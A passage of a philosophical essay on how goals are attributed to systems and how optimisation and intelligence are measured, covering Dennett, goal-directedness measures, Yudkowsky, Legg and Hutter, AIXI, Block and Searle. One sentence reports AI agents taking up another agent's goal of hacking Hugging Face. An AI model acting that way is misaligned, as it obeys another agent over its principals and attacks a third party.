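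Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares, but they might not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. He also imagined a prediction contest in which a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and the human's success would look like magic to it if it had no idea of a goal.

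This is a good answer to Nozick. The Martian can manage with the longer description, but which description is shorter does not depend on what an observer needs. Dennett likewise held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

### Two attempts at a formula

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a thing's behaviour. A *device* explanation gives a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* explanation gives a goal and assumes that the thing pursues it fairly rationally. The method starts by treating the two as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence, to calculate how likely the thing is to be an agent.

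In their informal examples, physics explains a falling stone better than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which leaves the curved path of a thrown stone unexplained. For a thermostat, the device explanation, "heat if it is too cold", and the agent explanation, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally good. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead, the device explanation is a huge list of numbers, whereas the agent explanation is that it wants to win at Go. In experiments on a simple grid, the method classified some paths as those of a device reacting to what is in front of it and others as those of an agent heading for a coloured balloon.

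The odds depend on choices that we cannot settle by observing the behaviour. If only the length of an explanation counts, a device explanation can include a general routine for turning goals into actions, so it need never be longer than the agent explanation plus the fixed length of that routine. Penalising computing time prevents this, but the agent's planning is then exempt from the penalty, and almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of each goal twice. That seems reasonable, but many other penalties would seem equally reasonable.

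MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They use entropy, a measure of randomness, so that they can assume as little as possible about the thing beyond its goal and its competence.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps.

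1. For every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
2. Choose the level that best predicts what this mouse does, which here is 80%. Average the natural logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to the mouse's actual moves: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the same figure for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

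A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. Converted to bits, the scores equal the savings per move in the description-length test, which are 1 bit for the perfect mouse and about 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse. Unlike that test, the measure doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal. Instead, it avoids a goal tailored to the twitching creature's movements by letting the observer define goals only by outcomes, such as getting the cheese.

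MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated world with a cliff to avoid and a square to reach. Scores fell towards zero as the behaviour became more random. They also fell when the target grew from one square to as many as four, even though the behaviour was still the best possible. This makes sense because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. The idea behind *optimisation power* is to measure how small a target a process hits.

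The drawback of comparing behaviour only with chance is that a coin that always lands heads gets the top score for the goal of landing heads. The measure doesn't test whether the rule "always heads" would predict the behaviour equally well. Similarly, a mouse that can only turn right gets the top score for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the right. Its score drops to zero once the cheese is on the left half the time. A high score therefore means little unless someone has varied the circumstances.

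The measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, even when the goal in question is getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. A deeper difficulty is that the mouse may be good at avoiding cheese, or it may want cheese and be perfectly bad at getting it. Both descriptions are short and predict every move. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that simplicity is not enough to decide between such descriptions.

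### Two critiques from 2025

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can only be measured relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices that the thing being measured does not determine. They take four properties that an agent must have, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

The first requirement is individuality, meaning a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing with it. The second requirement is that the agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this requirement, but a wall falling because a wrecking ball hit it does not. However, whether something counts as the source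 of an action in a causal model depends on which variables the modeller includes.

The third property is having a goal, and the argument is the same as for the lectern. The jammed thermostat raises the same problem, and so does a rock, which might have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero even fits everything, because no action is then better than any other and whatever a thing does is optimal. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The fourth property is adaptivity, which means that what happens to the agent changes what it does. A thermostat seems to adapt because it responds differently to cold and warm rooms, but one can also see it as following a single fixed rule, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

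These arguments show that an observer has to make choices. Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, but they give less support for it. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, which is Dennett's criterion. They leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

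*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' 2024 measure in particular. Its first example removes the cheese from the maze, so that a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. The formula gives both a score of zero, but zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every mouse is as goal-directed towards cheese as it could be. A stone that craves cheese but can't move raises the same problem. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the result depends on how the modeller describes the choice. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial defence, because they had already said that a low score means a lack of evidence and not necessarily a lack of goals. But this means that their measure can't detect the goal of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole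 unless someone also tests what the cat does when there is a mouse.

A more serious problem is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals predict the same turns. Experiments can separate some of these goals, but they can never separate every possible pair.

Adding a second mouse creates a different problem, because the measure becomes hard to calculate. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival faces the same question. Because each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This difficulty doesn't show that the mice lack goals.

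Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a second program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognisable. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because it used simple artificial tasks and raw internal numbers, and they acknowledge that the second program may have been at fault. Their main conclusion is that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of that system, though they accept that such measurements can still be useful.

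### Whose purpose is it?

If frame-dependence ruled out purpose in the plant, it would rule out human purpose too, so a defender of the narrow view can't use it against the plant alone. The person with the stick is human, and someone studying the cook also has to decide whether her shopping list is part of her, and whether she wants salt, better soup, or her guests' approval.

The defender might say that the cook knows what she wants from the inside, without any observer or frame. Dennett agreed that intelligent beings who talk and make bets with one another cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, but this concerns what they need to get along. People are not always reliable guides to their own goals. Dennett thought that when someone is deceiving herself or holds contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes.

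Dennett went further in *Real Patterns*, arguing that two different patterns in a person's behaviour could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. In his example, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, for instance about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each is right some of the time. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the conflict, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

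That doesn't make all interpretations equally good. Dennett pointed out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but while people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has got rich by betting on them.

On this account, the describer chooses which pattern to use, but the pattern exists in the behaviour before anyone describes it. Millhouse (2021) thinks Dennett left it unclear how real this makes beliefs and desires, and proposes a stricter criterion. On his view, a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can read it off the system. If that takes a long, specially made program, much of the pattern presumably comes from the interpreter.

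Some critics want an account of agency to do more than identify patterns in behaviour. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that attributions of agency may vary with the observer, and favours a theory that explains how an agent starts an action. Dennett did think these patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. This shows that beliefs and desires belong in a causal explanation, but it doesn't explain what starts a particular action.

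Others say that a machine's goal belongs to whoever uses it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this an old reflex and answers it with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. The case shows that what the human operator wanted would have been a poor predictor of what the agents would do. It does not show that the goal mattered to the agents in Jonas's sense, because people had built all of them.

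The describer's freedom also depends on what is being described. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so only its connection to a boiler makes its states about heat. Dennett imagined improving the thermostat bit by bit, giving it eyes that can recognise shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for the cheapest fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit it and fewer interpretations would fit what it does, until in practice only one is left. A describer can attribute almost any desire to a lectern, far fewer to a mouse, and very few to a cook who is asking where the salt is.

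## Measuring how strongly a process optimises

Knowing that a mouse wants cheese helps us predict its turns, but it doesn't tell us how much the mouse achieves by reaching the cheese. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure this without reference to brains or human tasks, which he developed a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It applies to any *optimisation process*, meaning any process that reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some ordering and are rare among the possible outcomes.

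### Sorting ten cards

The measure starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes. The observer counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the *optimisation power* in bits. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, so a fraction of one in a million gives about 20 bits.

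Suppose someone shuffles ten cards numbered 1 to 10 and a machine puts them in ascending order. Ten cards have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one is ascending.

Optimisation power = −log₂(1 ÷ 3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits

A cheaper machine leaves the 6 and the 7 the wrong way round. If the ranking depends on how many pairs of cards are out of order, ten outcomes are at least as good as this one: the perfect order and the nine orders with one neighbouring pair swapped. The machine scores −log₂(10 ÷ 3,628,800), or about 18.5 bits. A result can score highly without being the best possible. *Optimization* makes the same point about a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a car.

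Now suppose the cards come from a dispenser that can only deal them in ascending or descending order, and the machine selects ascending. The cards end up in the same order as before, but only two orders were possible, so the result scores one bit. If the dispenser could only deal them in ascending order, the result would score zero. The score depends on the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the process.

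One commenter on Yudkowsky's second essay gave the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads. This AI can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone.

The ranking matters as much as the baseline because it determines which changes count. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone sets a switch that saves the world, and setting it gives off a little waste heat. The heat makes the surroundings more disordered, but the person cares about the switch, not the heat. Another commenter asked whether a different mind might notice only the heat and conclude that the person was trying to produce it. Likewise, any order of the cards could be the goal if someone picks the ranking after seeing the order. The description-length test rules out goals fitted to the outcome in this way.

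### Dividing by resources

A machine could sort the cards by trying one order after another until it found the right one. This might take 3,628,800 attempts, while a person who slots each card into its place needs at most 45 comparisons. Both score 21.8 bits. A commenter named Tim Tyler objected in 2008 that if a measure ignores time, trials and resources, the best method is usually an exhaustive search.

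Yudkowsky avoided this result by distinguishing power from intelligence. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so the person sorting cards scores far higher than the exhaustive search. By this standard, natural selection is powerful but stupid, because it uses so much time and material.

The distinction also helps answer the objection that wealth lets people hit small targets too. Someone who inherits a fortune can bring about outcomes that were very unlikely before, without becoming any cleverer. Another reader complained that cutting off a man's limbs would count as making him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that if he could still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

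Dividing by resources requires knowing what to count as a resource. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve more than Einstein, and remembering a password takes hardly any brainpower. His advantage disappears only if the observer counts the money as a resource, as well as the effort of typing. Another commenter described two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. It is unclear whether that energy is part of the process or part of its surroundings.

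The division itself is also crude. *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's reply to the economist Robin Hanson, compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing gives both the same score. But a random guess hits a 40-bit target about once in a trillion tries, so the first mind could do nearly as well by guessing if each guess took one operation. Hitting an 80-bit target would take about a trillion times as many guesses, so the second mind must be using a much better method.

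Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. One mind would then rank above another if it did better with the same resources, and some pairs could not be ranked. Market prices could put different resources on one scale, but he pointed out that this leaves the valuation to the people who set the prices. Prices would also not help measure the intelligence of the market itself.

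### Easy searches and breadth

The AI researcher Shane Legg objected that even a simple process can find a tiny target in a huge space if the space is smooth and slopes steadily towards the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be almost impossible to find if nothing nearby indicates where it is.

A commenter named Toby compared two tasks, each of which is to write out 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

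Yudkowsky replied that the first task only seems easy because people immediately think of a program that solves it. A mind that could only try strings at random would find the song first. He argued that random selection is the only absolute standard of easiness, and that we should measure human impressions of difficulty separately, by how hard it is to find a method that works. This is a fair defence of the number of bits as a measure of rarity, but it means that the number is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task needs.

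Tyler added that the space of possible outcomes often has no clear limit. In a search for a short program that prints the human genome, allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one shrinks the share of good programs so much that the score rises by about 72 billion bits. The task probably gets no harder, though, since nobody needs to look at the longer programs.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it requires breadth as well as efficiency. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat the world champion, but it could optimise only within chess. A tiger will follow a fleeing person, wait under a tree and adapt to many tricks, but it cannot guard against poisoned meat, a kind of problem it never learned to handle. Humans can also find solutions outside the problem as stated. Yudkowsky wanted his definition to include such shortcuts,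 noting that in real life, unlike in chess, a player may take the opponent's queen off the board.

Requiring breadth means that a machine does not count as intelligent just because it performs one difficult trick. However, a "cross-domain" measure needs a list of domains and a way to weight them. If the list contains only things that people find useful or interesting, the measure again relies on a human standard.

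### Alternatives to counting outcomes

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares Yudkowsky's count with three other ways of measuring optimisation. The first keeps his ranking but replaces the count with the probability that an outcome at least this good would have happened by default, for instance if the process had done nothing. If a dealer leaves the cards in perfect order a quarter of the time, sorting them counts as only two bits. This seems a clear improvement, because outcomes are seldom equally likely.

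The measure still requires someone to find the default probabilities. One commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement should get different scores in the two places. They argued that working out the right default is "the entire problem", because it amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, so it gives no basis for choosing between a machine that always leaves one pair of cards swapped and one that sorts them perfectly half the time and throws them on the floor the other half. A utility function could provide one. The second alternative therefore measures utility from the worst possible outcome upwards, and calculates what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Its weakness is that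 every score depends on the worst outcome, so adding a catastrophe to the list changes the result even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening.

The third alternative comes from the AI researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. The difference between two actions can then be measured in bits. But each bit corresponds to one unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits without changing any preference or choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds no measure that uses utilities and avoids these problems.

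### Universal intelligence

Legg had tried to solve the problem of breadth a year before he commented on Yudkowsky's essay. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward if it is right. Guessing "one" every time wins half the rounds on average, which is the best any agent can do with fair coins.

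The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, described only by how it chooses actions given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
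- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to that environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only three environments: two simple games with complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A basic learner that earned 0.8 in each simple game and nothing at chess would score 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.3. A perfect chess program that earned nothing in the other two games would score about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to rank below a very basic learner.

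Planning ahead also raises the score. In another game, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then collect a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb, while one that looks only one step ahead will normally stay at the bottom.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter think that intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as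 a basis for defining intelligence. One can agree that a simple explanation is a good first guess without agreeing that success in simple environments should count for more.

Unlike ordinary intelligence tests, the measure has no human content. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human sensory information. Yudkowsky takes efficiency into account, but Legg and Hutter do not, so an agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would get full credit.

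### An ideal agent that nobody can run

AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely. After each observation, it discards the environments that do not fit. It then considers every possible future in the remaining environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

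This defines AIXI exactly, but no computer can run it, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. A computer can keep finding shorter programs but can never confirm that it has found the shortest. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. For the same reason, no one can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, although testing the agent on a large sample of environments could give an estimate.

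AIXI would not be the best agent for every job, either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. It would start with no knowledge of roads, while an ordinary self-driving system starts with a great deal. AIXI's advantage is in its average performance across all environments, most of which are nothing like Earth.

### The choice of reference machine

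The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore uses a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Switching to another machine changes complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. A few extra bits hardly matter for a very long string of data, but in the formula each bit halves or doubles an environment's weight, so a difference of 10 bits can change it about a thousandfold.

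Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. In their example, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. Some reference machines give this one environment a weight of 0.999. An agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. Whatever first move AIXI makes on its own machine, someone can choose another machine on which that move leads to hell and AIXI scores close to zero. With the right machine, an agent that always does nothing can score close to the maximum.

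A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI itself perform poorly. Suppose the machine makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some fixed routine will leave it with no reward forever. As long as the routine brings in a modest reward, AIXI will follow it and never learn that this belief is false. If the routine is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence.

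They describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and one could reply that bad results from contrived machines do not discredit the measure itself. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. This may well be true of the machines people would actually choose, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short program to translate to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. If people choose whichever machine seems natural to them, the formula depends on a human preference, which it was meant to avoid.

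### Judging a process by its results

Suppose someone finds a sealed box that takes in ten shuffled cards and returns them in order. A random shuffle would do that once in 3,628,800 attempts on average, so the result needs an explanation other than luck. For the wide view, the main attraction of optimisation power is that the finder can learn this without knowing what is inside the box or whether it has anything in common with a brain.

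The explanation need not be an optimisation process. The box might return a different pack that was already in order, which the finder could check by marking the original cards. Physics has a more extreme example. A planet's actual path satisfies an exact mathematical condition that almost no other possible path meets, so one commenter asked Yudkowsky whether the law behind it was infinitely intelligent. The number of bits alone does not rule this out. The planet does not count as an optimiser because, as with Dennett's lectern, a description without goals predicts its behaviour just as well.

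A fairly high score can be evidence against an optimiser. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits suggests that none was involved, although chance alone would do so well only once in 1,024 attempts. The observer needs to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one, and optimisation power measures only how likely it is without one.

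Repeated trials help, but the bits from independent tasks add up, so a box that sorts two packs scores 43.6 bits without being twice as capable as a box that sorts one. An average over many trials is a better measure of the box itself. Some of the credit may also belong to a process's designers. A Corolla, for example, is the product of a great deal of optimisation but does not optimise anything. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the program once, but the program had to find good moves again in every game.

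A low score is harder to interpret, because a brilliant machine that cannot affect its surroundings would score zero bits, and a person who wants something ordinary may score very few. Measuring universal intelligence requires the tester to supply rewards that the agent pursues, which is possible with a rat or a program but hard to imagine with an economy.

Even if the box scores perfectly, we can't tell from the score what is inside. It might be a person who understands numbers, a short sorting program, or a machine that tries every order until a light comes on.

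## What thought may require beyond pursuing a goal

Few people would say that a short card-sorting program thinks, however well it sorts. If it doesn't, thinking requires more than reaching goals. Philosophers have proposed several requirements, each of which excludes some things that pursue goals well. For the wide view, it matters whether a requirement excludes these things because they are unlike humans or because they lack something that a very different being could have.

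### The possibility of error

A representation can be wrong about what it stands for, but it is hard to explain how a physical state could be wrong about anything. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), the American philosopher Fred Dretske began with natural signs, which cannot be false. Spots can indicate measles, for example, but if a child's spots come from an allergy, they do not mean measles, and only a doctor who reads them that way is mistaken.

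Dretske used functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank. It keeps that function even when it is stuck at "full", so it misrepresents a tank that is nearly empty. But the gauge has its function only because people gave it one. For a representation not to depend on anyone's purposes, its function must come from somewhere else, such as natural selection or learning.

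Dretske tested this idea on bacteria that contain tiny magnets. *Magnetic nanocrystals in organisms* (2009) explains that the magnets passively line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field, and the cell then swims. The field slopes down towards the north in the northern hemisphere and towards the south in the southern hemisphere. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), the bacteria swim in those directions, which takes them down to the oxygen level they prefer. Dretske considered bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. A bar magnet held near them can make them swim up towards the surface and die.

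The bacterium's magnet lined up with the field around it, as it always does, but the field no longer led to safe water. The magnet misrepresented something if its function is to indicate the direction of safe water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the field. Natural selection favoured magnets that followed the field and thereby led to safe water, so the bacterium's history does not show which of these is the function. Researchers in New England found a barbell-shaped bacterium that swims the opposite way from its neighbours, and whether it is going the wrong way or has different needs cannot be determined from its magnet alone. Rosin, in *Bacteria and magnets*, denies that such bacteria navigate at all, because navigating requires the ability to move in any desired direction relative to the field.

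Dretske concluded that an organism this simple cannot misrepresent anything. An animal that recognises a predator by smell, sound and sight, and keeps learning new signs of it, could more plausibly do so. All these signs trigger the same inner state, and the list of signs keeps changing, so the state's function cannot be to indicate one particular smell or sound. Only the predator stays the same, so the state indicates the predator and is wrong when a harmless smell triggers it. A sceptic could reply that the state stands for whatever signs are on the list at the time. Even so, a thing does not need to look or feel like a human to keep learning new signs of a predator. Bacteria and the thermostat cannot do this, but an octopus could.

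### Block's lookup table

Some philosophers hold that behaviour settles whether a thing thinks, as long as we include what it would do in other circumstances. The best-known behavioural test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that this is a test of average human intelligence, since a machine has to make the kinds of mistakes ordinary people make. If so, a brilliant Martian might fail because it didn't make those mistakes.

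Human judges can also be too generous. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recalls a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore leaves out the judge and asks whether the capacity to reply sensibly to anything would be enough for intelligence, by which he means something like having thought or reason.

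Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and store in a machine those in which the second party's replies make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. The machine can chat about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance.

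Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block uses a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. He adds that a smaller version might be feasible if it used Basic English, which has only 850 words, stored shared openings once, and made as many mistakes as a bored human would. He admits that these tricks only delay the point at which the table grows too large.

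Block's reply works against defining thought in terms of behaviour, but it doesn't make behaviour poor evidence of thought. In a universe of limited size, anything that talks sensibly about everything for long enough must be doing more than retrieving stored answers. One could add a requirement to the definition that a thing reply sensibly without explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block points out that this limit is a condition on how a thing produces its behaviour, and he set out to prove that a definition of thought needs such a condition. He also warns that human brains may only postpone this growth, in which case a strict version of the requirement would exclude us.

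Block's requirement is deliberately modest, ruling out one way of producing behaviour without insisting on the human way. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. The weakness of his account is that he cannot say exactly what the table lacks. He suggests a "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, which is enough to exclude the table but gives little help with harder cases.

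### The Chinese room and borrowed meaning

By the late 1970s some AI researchers said computers already understood some ordinary language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. One program, by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about restaurants. If a story said a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could work out that he had not eaten it.

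In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing a computer program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the characters by shape. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out characters that a native speaker would take for sensible answers. He still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks. Unlike Block's machine, the room need not store every answer in advance, so Searle's argument is meant to apply to any program.

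According to the *systems reply*, the man is part of a larger system that includes the rules and his notes, and this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which a defender of the systems reply can deny. The Chinese answers might describe a childhood in Shanghai and a dislike of hamburgers, while the man grew up in Denver and loves them. That would be a reason to distinguish him from the system he runs, but it would not show that the system understands anything. Searle complains that the systems reply merely insists that it does. He also worries that the reply would imply that the man's stomach understands,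 since a stomach also processes information at some level of description.

The example relies on a distinction between *borrowed* and *original* meaning. A mark on a map has borrowed meaning because it stands for a bridge only when people read it that way. A walker's thought about the bridge has original meaning, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Searle holds that the symbols in a computer have only borrowed meaning, which comes from the people who program and use it. Some philosophers, including Frederick Adams, hold that cognition requires original meaning.

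Dennett denied that any meaning is original in this sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also works. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin would have been a mistake. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts that coin, accepting it is now correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The meaning of its "coin accepted" state depends on what people use the machine for.

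Few people object to this account of a drinks machine, but Dennett extended it to humans. He imagined someone who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may develop projects she never planned. If the robot's meanings are still borrowed because she built it for her own ends, then human meanings are borrowed too, since natural selection shaped human brains in ways that helped genes spread.

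Searle's side can answer that natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no purposes, so some meaning must be original rather than borrowed. But that doesn't help the narrow view much, because if evolution can produce original meaning without any purpose, it may have done so in many creatures besides humans. And if all meaning is borrowed, including ours, then having borrowed meaning isn't enough to rule out thought.

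Searle thought that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that a program cannot supply. In his view, even a network of water pipes that copied every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand nothing. But he thought Martians with brains made of different stuff might have the right powers, and so could also understand. He compared the question of whether they do to whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. However, scientists know what photosynthesis produces and can test for it, whereas Searle doesn't explain how to test for understanding without relying on behaviour, which he thinks can mislead.

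### Language and the concept of belief

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, agrees that Turing's test cannot show whether a computer means anything, but for a different reason. The test hides how the computer's words relate to things in the world. A judge would need to see what causes the computer's responses, and the computer would need a history of dealing with objects and other speakers. Davidson had already argued that thought requires language.

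*Thought and Talk* (Davidson, 1975) discusses a dog that has chased a squirrel through the woods and is barking up the wrong tree. Davidson suspected that it is anthropomorphic to say, as we naturally would, that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree. One difficulty is saying exactly what the dog believes. In an example from Couto (2022), a dog wags its tail when its owner, who is the president of the United States, comes home. We could say the dog believes that its owner is home or that the president is home, and its behaviour gives us no way to choose.

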